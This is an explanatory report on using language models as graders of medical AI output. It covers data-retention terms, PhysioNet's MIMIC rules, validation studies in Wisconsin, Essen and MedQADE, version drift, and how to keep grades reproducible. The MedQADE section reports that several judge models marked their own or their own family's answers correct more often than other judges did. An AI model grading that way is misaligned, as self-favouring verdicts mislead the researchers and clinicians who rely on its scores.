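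Moving to a newer grader can also change the data retention terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Business customers objected, and in September *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing away from the rule. Thirty days remains the default, but Anthropic now offers some customers zero retention with Fable temporarily while it introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

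In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised in August to keep zero data retention available for its strongest models, but it reserves the right to withdraw the option from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice.

A model's data terms can also differ on another company's cloud. Unless its cloud customers get an exemption, Google logs everything they send to OpenAI's GPT Luna models and keeps it for up to 30 days. It has no such rule for older OpenAI models. A hospital on Google's cloud that follows OpenAI's advice to replace GPT-4.1 with gpt-6-luna may therefore need to renegotiate its data terms as well as validate the new grader.

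### The 2025 preservation order

OpenAI's 30-day limit does not apply when the law requires longer storage, as it did for several months in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement over its training data. On 13 May, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the judge declined to reconsider a few days later, finding it too early to decide whether the demand was proportionate.

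According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered API customers, except those with zero retention.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them apparently news sites.

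A US team that used GPT-4.1 as a grader through the ordinary API in June 2025 could have expected OpenAI to delete the logs by the end of July. But in late October, OpenAI still held data from April to September. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could see the data and only use it to meet legal obligations, and that the court order did not change its training policy.

### PhysioNet's rules for MIMIC

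Many medical AI studies use MIMIC, a family of databases of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, requires researchers to sign an agreement not to share the data with third parties, including through an API. PhysioNet has still allowed some use of outside models, under conditions that have become stricter.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested four services: OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud (provided that researchers opted out of human review), Amazon Bedrock, Gemini on Google's Vertex cloud service, and Anthropic's Claude.

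PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025) endorses no service and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use an outside service must make sure that it does not keep the data, train on it or let staff read it. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertised as zero-retention may not meet these requirements because of internal logging or caching. It says researchers should not use a service if they cannot fully verify what happens to the data.

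Taken literally, that last condition rules out every closed grader, because no customer can fully verify what happens on a company's servers. PhysioNet says it can't either. It tells researchers to check a service's settings and written terms, so it presumably expects them to rely on both, but it holds them responsible if those turn out to be wrong.

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can send patients' records to a company that has signed a business associate agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer these agreements, and both can store some data under them. A hospital may therefore be allowed to send its own patients' identifiable notes to a service that keeps them for 30 days, even though sending de-identified MIMIC notes to the same service would break PhysioNet's rules.

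### Closed graders inside a hospital's cloud

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested closed graders on real patient notes without using OpenAI's own service. The team, mostly from the University of Wisconsin, ran GPT-4o and o3-mini in the local health system's Azure cloud, which was set up to comply with HIPAA. They ran smaller open-weight models on on-site servers.

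The graders marked AI-written summaries of patients' records, each covering three to five earlier visits for a doctor about to see the patient again. Seven human raters had already scored 200 of these summaries with the PDSQI-9, a form that rates nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and whether the wording stigmatises the patient. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) explains that existing forms for judging doctors' notes were often unsuitable for text written by a language model.

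Like the human raters, the graders received the original notes, the summary and the rating form. On 40 test summaries, the team compared the median score from the seven human raters with the median from seven runs of each grader. With five worked examples in its prompt, o3-mini agreed most closely with the human raters (intraclass correlation 0.818, 95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). Each evaluation took o3-mini 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while the human raters needed about 10 minutes.

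This is strong agreement, and replacing one of the human raters with o3-mini did not significantly change how well the raters agreed. But taking the median of seven runs smooths out variation, so a hospital that ran the grader once per summary might see lower agreement. The scores also differed systematically (p < 0.001). The median difference between o3-mini and the raters was 0, but the middle half of the differences ran from 0 to 1 point.

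Using several graders did not help. When copies of o3-mini discussed each summary before agreeing on a score, the correlation was 0.768. In one case the copies agreed on a 5 for organisation, while o3-mini alone gave a 3, the same as the human median.

In a second test, Croxford and colleagues used 31 AI-generated lists of patients' current medical problems, based on MIMIC notes. The correlation for o3-mini was 0.710. This time the grader received the experts' reference answer as well as the note, the AI system's list and the rubric. Together, these are everything a company would need to train a model for the task. The team published the results in May 2025, when PhysioNet's suggestions still included Azure.

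When the grader is run this way, a contract between the health system and Microsoft governs the notes, but they are still sent to an outside company's computers. Microsoft says its staff may analyse prompts for harmful content and signs of misuse, and that some customers can apply to change this monitoring. A hospital that wants to rule out human review therefore has to arrange that separately.

### Promises and verification

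A hospital can confirm from its own records what it sent to a grader, but it has to rely on what the company says about storage and training. It can't inspect the company's disks or training data, and tests for contamination can miss text that a model learned from without memorising.

There is some reason to trust a company's promise not to train on the data it receives. A company caught training on hospital records against its own terms could face lawsuits and lose customers in every regulated industry, and it would gain only a tiny addition to its training data. Deliberate cheating is probably a smaller risk than a sharing option that someone turned on to save money, a batch job that a zero-retention agreement doesn't cover, or a new model with different terms. Researchers can check for these last three problems before they send anything.

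Technical safeguards could reduce the need to trust the grader's owner. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse in stored text without letting the company's staff read it. The text stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. This would protect the stored copy, but the grader still has to process the text in readable form. Most customers would also have to trust OpenAI's description of the system.

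Researchers with a private test can also look for signs that a company has trained on it. They could split the questions at random, have the company's closed model grade answers to one half, and have doctors grade answers to the other. When the company releases a new model, the researchers would give it both halves and have the same doctors grade all its answers. If the new model was trained on the material sent for grading, it should do better on that half. About 290 questions in each half would usually be enough to detect a difference between 70% and 80% correct. Researchers can use the withheld half only once for each company, because testing the new model sends those questions to the company too.

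Researchers who can't accept even that exposure can run an open-weight grader on their own machines, if they can find one that grades well enough.

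## Open-weight judges tested on German clinical text

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight graders on texts from a German university hospital. It left out closed models because European data-protection law restricts sending patients' records to outside companies. None of the six could reliably replace experts.

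### Texts, experts and judges

The hospital's experts had already rated four sets of German texts for other studies:

| Texts | Written by | Experts | Experts' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports** | Qwen3-235B | 3 or 4 clinicians each | Score seven criteria from 1 to 5 |
| **97 summaries of nursing records** | Qwen3-235B | At least 4 raters each | Score eight criteria from 1 to 5, and answer yes or no on two |
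| **35 pairs of discharge summaries** | A person and Qwen3-235B | 4 clinicians | Pick the better text on five criteria, or call a tie |
| **710 sections of letters to cancer patients** | Llama 3.3 70B | 2 oncologists | Mark errors and say how serious they are |

The criteria for the first two sets come from an adapted PDSQI-9, the form that Croxford's team used in Wisconsin. The letters explain in plain language what a board of specialists recommends after studying the patient's tumour. A section counted as faulty if either oncologist found a major or critical error in it.

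Three of the judges were Alibaba models: two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons before answering, and the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B. The others were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral's Magistral Small and Google's MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training.

The team wrote three prompts for each task. The plain prompt gave the criteria as the experts had seen them, the "rules" prompt added definitions from the handbook used to train the experts, and the "examples" prompt added finished judgments. The team also tried a majority vote of three models with the plain prompt. They ran every judgment three times, but the whole audit took only 61.1 GPU-hours, about two and a half days on one GPU.

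### Replacing the experts

To see what would change if a judge replaced the experts, Pakull and colleagues took a judge that had done well on each kind of task and compared its verdicts with the experts' consensus:

| Task | Judge | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | GPT-OSS-120B with examples | Different rating category in 57.2% of cases (48.5–64.8) |
| **Pairs** | GPT-OSS-120B with examples | Different winner in 41.7% of cases (26.9–58.4) |
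| **Errors** | Qwen3-235B with rules | Missed 10% of major or critical errors (5–18) |

The 57.2% makes the judge look worse than it was, because a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. The team gives no matching figure for replacing one clinician with another. Its human benchmark for average distance from the consensus was 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries. All the judges were significantly worse than this benchmark on the report summaries, but most were statistically no worse on the nursing summaries.

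Most of the errors ran in a consistent direction. On the reports, GPT-OSS-120B scored succinctness 1.31 points too high, accuracy 0.66 points too high and thoroughness 0.48 points too low. It overrated usefulness on the reports but underrated it on the nursing summaries, so a correction based on one set would make the scores on the other worse.

A standard agreement figure would have hidden much of this. On the report summaries, the judges reached up to 0.87 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. With the weights the team used, a score that is *d* points off on a five-point scale gets a credit of 1 − (*d*/4)², which is 0.94 for one point off. A judge that scored every summary one point too high would therefore give no correct scores but still have a weighted agreement of 94% before the correction for chance.

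In the pairwise task, the judge gave 175 verdicts (35 pairs on five criteria), and 73 of them differed from the experts' verdicts. The experts had called 14 ties, but the judge always picked a winner. If the 73 include those 14 ties, the judge reversed 59 of the 161 verdicts in which the experts had a favourite, or 37%.

On the patient letters, Qwen3-235B found 90% of the serious errors, partly by flagging a lot of text. Its agreement with the oncologists on AC1, the version of the measure without partial credit, was the lowest of any judge, at 0.517. If 90 of the 710 sections contained a serious error, an AC1 of 0.517 would imply about 200 false alarms. A doctor who read only the flagged sections would then check about 280 instead of 710 and miss nine errors. This might be acceptable for a first pass, but not as the only check before a letter goes to a patient. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B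 found only 62% of the errors with the same prompt, and MedGemma found only 13%.

### Why detailed rules made scoring worse

In the Essen audit, adding the handbook's definitions moved the scores of all six judges further from the experts', although researchers often recommend more detailed instructions to fix erratic grading. With the definitions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was off by an average of 1.67 points, out of a possible 4, on the thoroughness of report summaries.

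Pakull and colleagues suggest that a model has already learned from its training data what words such as "thorough" and "succinct" usually mean. A written definition replaces that meaning with one the model has to apply from scratch, while examples adjust the meaning it already has. Suppose a handbook defines a thorough nursing summary as one that includes everything the next shift needs to know. An experienced nurse can apply that definition at once, but a model has to work out what the next shift needs, and it may mark down a good summary for leaving out something trivial.

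The team did not test this explanation, but some of its results fit it. Examples brought three of the judges closer to the experts' scores, and on the nursing summaries the rules did the most harm on two abstract qualities, thoroughness and how far the summary condensed its source. Rules helped when the task was to find something definite. With them, four of the six judges each found a larger share of the serious errors, by 7.5 to 10.2 percentage points. Farrow and colleagues' experiment also supports the explanation, since rubrics that spelled out the expected facts brought different graders closer together. The length of the instructions may therefore matter less than whether they name something the judge can look for in the text.

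No prompt improved all three kinds of task for any model. Examples helped every judge pick winners but lowered Qwen3-235B's error detection score by 14.8 points. The majority vote was not clearly better than a single judge.

### Order and authorship

The judges compared each pair of discharge summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed 17% of verdicts for Qwen3-235B with reasoning, the lowest rate, and 34% for MedGemma, the highest. MedGemma agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement changed least, from 50% to 48%.

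The team also concludes that all six judges preferred model-written text, probably because of features common in such text. Self-preference is unlikely to be the main cause, because Qwen3-235B wrote the summaries and other judges preferred them more strongly than it did.

This preference is less well supported than the effect of order. When the order changed, MedGemma switched from the human's text to the model's in 32% of cases and from the model's to the human's in 2%. But a judge that favoured whichever text came first would produce the same pattern, because it would pick the human's text when it came first and the model's text after the swap.

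The overall results don't show whether GPT-OSS-120B is biased towards machine-written text. The experts favoured the human-written summary in 148 of 175 verdicts and the machine-written one in 13. GPT-OSS-120B also favoured the human-written summary, but by a smaller margin of 116 to 59. Random mistakes alone would move such a lopsided result towards an even split. If the published percentages all describe the same 175 verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B also chose the human-written summary in at least 7 of the 13 cases where the experts preferred the machine-written one, which looks more like poor judgment than a bias towards machine-written text.

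MedGemma and Magistral Small provide better evidence of a preference for the model's text. Averaging over both orders cancels the effect of position, and each judge then agreed with the experts only about 42% of the time, slightly below chance. Since the experts nearly always preferred the human's text, these two judges probably leaned towards the model's. With only 35 pairs, it is hard to say by how much.

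### MedQADE

Model judges came much closer to physicians on a simpler German task. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, a benchmark built from flashcards that German medical students use for revision. Each card is a statement with one gap. Five language models each filled in the gaps on 3,800 cards, giving 19,000 short answers.

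Ten physicians used a sample answer as a guide to mark each answer correct or incorrect, and abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. For a question about which vitamin matters for blood clotting, "phylloquinone" would be correct because it is another name for vitamin K, but "fat-soluble vitamins" would be too vague. All ten physicians marked 200 of the cards. Two marked each of the rest, and the tenth physician added a vote where those two had not settled every answer.

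Nine models then did the same job with the same guidelines. The table shows their agreement with the physicians' consensus on the 200 shared cards and their abstentions across all 19,000 answers. For comparison, Philipp and colleagues measured each physician's agreement with the consensus of the other nine, and the average kappa was 0.709.

| Judge | Weights | Kappa with physicians | Abstentions |
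|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | Closed | 0.694 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | Closed | 0.616 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | Closed | 0.602 | 8 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Closed | 0.595 | 10 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | Closed | 0.560 | 97 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | Open | 0.558 | 21 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | Closed | 0.541 | 29 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | Open | 0.444 | 804 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | Open | 0.327 | 1,218 |

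Gemini 3 Flash was close to the physicians' figure, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be noticeably worse or slightly better than the physicians. The best combination of five judges, which the team picked after seeing the results, improved on Gemini by only 0.001.

Five of the judges had also generated the answers. Four of them marked their own answers correct 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The exception, Qwen3-4B, did so 4.4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family. Unlike Flathers and colleagues' HealthBench estimates, these figures aren't adjusted for how lenient each judge is in general, so the true family bias could be smaller or larger.

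### Agreement without caution

Physicians abstained more on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. The two judges that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The two weakest abstained most often, but Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

Kappa doesn't measure caution, so a judge can match physicians' agreement without being as cautious as they are. Philipp and colleagues removed abstentions before calculating agreement, so abstaining didn't directly improve a judge's score. This is a little unfair to the models, since physicians could each skip the answers they found hardest, while Gemini was assessed on every answer.

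A low abstention rate is not always a fault. The guidelines asked raters to abstain only if they lacked the expertise, and a neurologist has more reason to abstain on a question about childbirth than a model trained on text from every specialty does. But Gemini disagreed with the consensus on about 120 of the roughly 980 shared-card answers that had one, and no abstention flagged any of them for a physician to check. More abstentions would help only if they fell mainly on the judge's mistakes, and the team did not test whether they would.

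### Open judges against closed ones

On MedQADE alone, closed models seem to be better judges, since the three open-weight models came sixth, eighth and ninth. But the open-weight models were small, with 4 to 27 billion parameters (weights), and the largest still ranked above GPT-5 Nano. Nobody has tested on MedQADE the larger models from the Essen audit, which have 80 to 235 billion parameters.

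The audit included no closed judges, so it can't show that they are better either. In Wisconsin, scores from the closed model o3-mini correlated closely with those of human raters on a version of the same form. But the summaries were in English, and a correlation can hide the kind of errors found in Essen. A fair comparison would have a closed model grade the Essen texts, perhaps inside the hospital's own cloud account.

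The grading task may affect how well a judge agrees with human graders more than whether its weights are open. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of patients' questions about surgery, a judge that sorted answers into four defined categories agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Judges did worse at deciding whether an answer showed appropriate uncertainty. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and human raters marked 50 answers for this, and all four judges passed more answers than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points.

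The two German studies therefore support using a well-tested judge for a first pass over short answers with a known solution, while physicians check a sample. They don't support replacing the people who review summaries and letters with any of the six Essen judges.

### What stored weights secure

Open weights solve the problem of withdrawal, because researchers keep the old version on their own disk. New versions can still change as abruptly as those of closed models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked 30% changed when it replaced version 3.1. It still wrote a detailed explanation tailored to each proposal, so the explanations alone would not have revealed the fault. A team that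 had kept version 3.1 could go back to it.

Researchers who store a model's weights can also run checks later, such as repeating a validation study or planting errors in old answers. They will not be able to do this with GPT-4.1 after it is shut down.

But storing a judge also preserves its faults. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on edited scientific claims. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of edits that preserved a claim's meaning, but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that altered how far the claim went beyond its evidence. Such judges give very stable results while missing most of the changes they should detect.

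Open weights also don't reveal the training data. GPT-OSS-120B did well enough in Essen to serve as the judge for two of the three tasks, but the Dublin tracker could find no training summary for its model family. Researchers with the weights can run as many memory tests as they like, but Zhang and Yang warn that a model can recognise a text without having been trained on it.

### What to store besides the weights

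The same weights can produce different grades on different equipment, partly because of differences in numerical precision, the number of bits used for each number. Qwen3-235B takes up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The Essen team ran a version compressed to 8 bits, which takes up half as much space, and the results may not hold for the full version.

Even two formats of the same size can give different output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran small models in two common 16-bit formats at temperature 0 and got different text on 49% to 100% of prompts. Much of the difference was in wording, but for one model on a set of maths problems, 19% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

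Hardware and batch size also affect results. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In the worst case, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a short maths exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, compared with about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit calculations, the variation on the exam disappeared.

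The software that runs the model can remove the effect of batch size, but usually doesn't by default. Slides from UNC Charlotte describe a test in which the uncompressed Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different replies, which shared the same first 102 tokens. After the software was changed to make the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

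The Essen team used the program vLLM, which now has a similar option. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the option is still in beta, and its developers have checked it on models including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B. vLLM's *Reproducibility* says that results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of the program. A team that wants identical output in ten years will therefore need a working chip of the same type as well as the stored files.

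The prompt has to stay the same, including its wording, its examples and the order of the answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rephrasing a request without changing its meaning reduced agreement on all four tasks.

An open-weight judge can still give the same answer different marks if its sampling settings allow randomness. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, ran the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on local hardware at a temperature of 0.2, which allows a little randomness, and had it mark a subset of medical answers five times. Although the weights stayed the same, the intraclass correlation between the repeated marks was 0.94 on one set of questions but only 0.69 on another, about medicines.

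For the Essen audit, the full list would look like this:

| What to store | What the team used |
|---|---|
| **Weights and precision** | For example, Qwen3-235B at 8 bits and GPT-OSS-120B at 4 bits |
| **Software** | vLLM, and a second program that forced answers into a fixed format |
| **Hardware** | Nvidia A100 and H100 chips |
| **Prompt** | The full text for each task, with any rules and examples |
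| **Sampling settings** | The values each model's maker recommends, with three random seeds |

Even with open weights, a model's name alone does not identify exactly what was run. Philipp and colleagues list one of their judges as "gemma3:27b", which gives the model and its size but not its numerical precision. They called their best judge through gemini-flash-latest, an alias that can be moved to a different model, and recorded that it pointed to a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash.

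How repeatable the grades must be depends on how a team uses them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a fixed snapshot of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 general prompts, and ran the comparison twice at temperature 0. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by about one point. A team that reports an average can tolerate that much variation if it repeats the run and publishes the spread. The variation is too large for a hospital that uses a judge to decide which patient letters a doctor should check, because the same faulty letter might pass on one run and fail on the next.

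## An audit of twelve judge models and other ways to keep grades repeatable

A team that can't store its grader can keep a fixed set of answers and have the grader mark them again from time to time. Since the answers stay the same, the grader has changed if the marks shift by more than chance would explain. Sunkavalli (2026) tried this in an August audit of twelve judge models, described in *LLM Judges as Raters*. The audit used school essays, so the results apply only partly to medicine.

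### The essays and the judges

The main set was 977 practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored five skills out of 200, for a total out of 1,000. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays. Each essay had only one set of these scores, and there was no information about the markers. A second set had 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained raters.

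Six of the judges were Claude models, three were Amazon's Nova models, two were Meta's Llama models and one was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Sunkavalli ran them all through Amazon's cloud service. The audit includes no model from OpenAI or Google, the two companies whose models medical researchers use most often as graders. Each judge scored every essay at least three times. The whole project took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

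Sunkavalli wrote down his hypotheses and methods before collecting data. He uploaded the plan to a public registry only after collecting the data, so the only proof of the order is his own file history. But he reports the predictions that failed, which is some reason to trust him.

### What changed between versions

The audit compares five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. Weighted kappa is kappa with partial credit for near misses.

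| Older → newer version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5** | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6** | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6** | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| **Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite** | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
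| **Llama 3.3 → Llama 4** | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five changes in the average score were larger than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet graded more leniently after one update and much more harshly after the next, so a team can't predict the direction of a change from the previous one.

The correlations hardly changed. Correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness, and it even rose slightly when Sonnet's scores dropped by 133 points. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same too. A team that monitored only correlation would have missed all of these shifts.

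Repeatability varied much less than strictness. Sunkavalli calculated how much of the variation in a judge's scores came from real differences between essays and how much from rerunning the judge. His target was for 80% to come from the essays. Nine judges reached it with a single run, and the other three needed the average of two. The older and newer versions in each of the five pairs needed the same number of runs.

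Averaging more runs made the scores steadier but did not correct a judge's strictness. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two human raters were from each other.

### The twelve fixed essays

These five comparisons show what happens when a team switches to a successor model with a new name, as users of GPT-4.1 will have to. To detect changes in a model whose name stayed the same, Sunkavalli set aside 12 other essays and had each judge score them at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, when the date changed, and at the end.

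Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the audit. After it had scored the Portuguese essays, its provider reclassified it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. The service refused all 12 test requests. Sunkavalli kept the Portuguese scores and went without English ones, because his plan ruled out substituting another model. The fixed essays revealed no change in the other judges.

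This was an easy test of the method, because any program can detect when a service refuses its requests. Sonnet 4 also completed only one round of the fixed essays, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese score. Sunkavalli has no other round to compare it with and so can't show that the model behaved the same way throughout.

In a better test of the method, he drew small samples from the scores he already had. With 20 essays, comparing the old and new scores detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. Monitoring kappa instead was less efficient, detecting even the 133-point change only 77% of the time with 20 essays.

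### What applies to medical answers

The sizes of these shifts do not apply to medicine. When Sunkavalli replaced the five separate marks with one overall mark, some judges' strictness on the same essays changed by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. A grader's strictness on discharge summaries is therefore a poor guide to its strictness on replies to patients. A new version of a grader might also shift less on a rubric of yes-or-no criteria than on a 200-point scale, but the audit did not test such a rubric.

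Adjusting each version of Sonnet separately, using 100 human-scored essays, removed the false 133-point drop on average, with a remaining error of up to about 13 points either way. Adjustment worked less well for individual essays. Nova Lite put 57% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark before adjustment and 26% afterwards. A medical team could use the same method to correct a chatbot's average score, but not to decide whether a particular reply is safe to send.

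### A procedure for a medical comparison

The hospital team that had GPT-4.1 compare three chatbots would make its 12,000 verdicts traceable by first choosing a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and checking that the owner won't shut it down before other researchers can repeat the work. The team would also set aside some answers, ranging from excellent to dangerous, for clinicians to mark.

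During grading, the team's program should save the exact prompt, the grader's full reply, the time and the model identifier that the service returns with each call. The identifier can show that an alias now points to a different model or that a cloud service has upgraded the model automatically. It won't show a change in the software around the model, which is one reason to use the fixed answers as well. The program should also send the three chatbots' answers to the grader in random order. If it graded chatbot A on Monday and chatbot C on Friday, a change in the grader on Wednesday would look like a difference between the chatbots.

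The grader marks the fixed answers twice at the start, to show how much its verdicts vary when nothing has changed, and again at set intervals until the end. Comparing these rounds can reveal a change in the verdicts without clinicians. If there is one, clinicians' marks show whether the grader has become more or less accurate, and they provide the error rates for correcting its scores.

Before grading starts, the team also writes down how large a shift in the grades will make it regrade everything. Otherwise it might see which chatbot benefits before deciding whether a shift matters. If the shift exceeds that limit, the grader marks all the saved answers again in one batch. If the grader's original snapshot is no longer available, a new grader has to mark them all, or the team needs a bridging study.

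### How many fixed answers detect a five-point shift

Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of noticing that the average score has moved by five points out of 100, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of fixed answers it needs is roughly:

number = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / shift)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. SD is the standard deviation of the changes in score, which is large if some answers gain many points while others lose many.

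Suppose, as in the bridging example, that 10% of verdicts change from fail to pass and 5% from pass to fail, which raises the average score by five points. For a single criterion, the change is +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475. Each answer's score is the average of ten criteria, so the change in that score has a tenth of the variance and an SD of 0.121, or 12.1 points. The formula gives 7.84 × (12.1 / 5)², or about 46 answers.

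Fifty answers would be a sensible minimum. Each check would take 500 grading calls, and a clinician spending 30 seconds on each verdict could mark all the answers once in just over four hours. The minimum of fifty assumes that the ten verdicts on an answer change independently. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the team would need nearly 90 answers. With only two criteria per answer, roughly as in HealthBench Professional, it would need about 230 even if the verdicts were independent.

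A test using Sunkavalli's essays would need a smaller sample. For his five pairs, the SD was between 47 and 104 points out of 1,000, so 7 to 34 essays would be enough to detect a shift of 50 points. He averaged three runs for each score, which removes some of the noise.

The team should set the trigger below five points, because if the true shift is exactly five, the measured shift will be below five about half the time. With 50 answers and an SD of 12.1, the trigger that matches the calculation is about 3.4 points.

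Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A team that checks an unchanged grader 12 times has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. It could confirm each alarm with a second run before regrading. It could also accept only a 1% risk of a false alarm at each check, which would take about 70 answers.

The average can also stay the same while the verdicts change, as it did for GPT-4 on the heart patients' interviews. So the team needs a second trigger, based on the number of dangerous errors the grader used to catch but now passes.

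### JudgeArena's run records

Much of this record-keeping can be automatic. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that has a model compare pairs of answers on general chat tests and saves a record of every run. The record includes the exact command, all the settings (including any left at their defaults), the software versions, and the start and finish times. The software also saves the judge's result for each pair in a separate table.

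The record also contains hashes of the judge's instructions and the list of test questions. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one letter of the text changes. Two teams can compare hashes to check that they used the same prompt without reading it. In medicine, where many researchers don't publish their prompts, software that saves them by default would solve a good part of the problem.

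The paper gives two of the tested models average ranks of 2.222 and 3.056 in its text, but 2.111 and 3.167 in its table. Saved results are useful here because anyone who has them can work out which figures are right.

Lushtaku and colleagues write in an appendix that the record is enough to reconstruct any evaluation fully, but in their limitations section they make exceptions for changes in hosted closed models and variation in chip calculations. Scores from different versions of JudgeArena probably won't be comparable, so a team that wants to compare a new system with old ones has to run them all again. The software also does nothing about contamination. Its list of recorded fields doesn't include the model identifier that a hosted service returns, so a medical team would have to add it.

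A complete record doesn't make a judge's grades correct. The best judges in the audit reached a kappa of only 0.17 with the preferences of ordinary users. People also find such answers hard to judge, and the researchers reached only about 0.2 when they re-marked 200 comparisons.

### Fixed scoring code for cancer decisions

A program that follows fixed rules gives the same answer the same score every time. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a program to score nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US body, and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer.

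The models had to put their answers in named fields, such as the decision, the next step and any missing information. The program repairs common formatting mistakes, then checks whether the model was right to go ahead or to stop and ask for more information. Finally, it compares the content with the expected answer. A next step must share enough words with the guideline and must not recommend anything the guideline rules out.

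For the colorectal cases, the program compares lists of drugs. If the patient received FOLFOX and bevacizumab and the model recommends FOLFOX and cetuximab, one of the two entries matches. Precision and recall are both one half, so F1 is 0.5. The program requires 0.67 for "correct", so it scores this answer as "partial".

Two oncologists checked a sample of the program's verdicts and agreed with 228 of 245 (93.1%). Weighted kappa was 0.939 for one and 0.790 for the other. These figures are higher than most in this field, but the doctors saw the program's verdicts before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely. In most validation studies of model graders, clinicians mark the answers independently.

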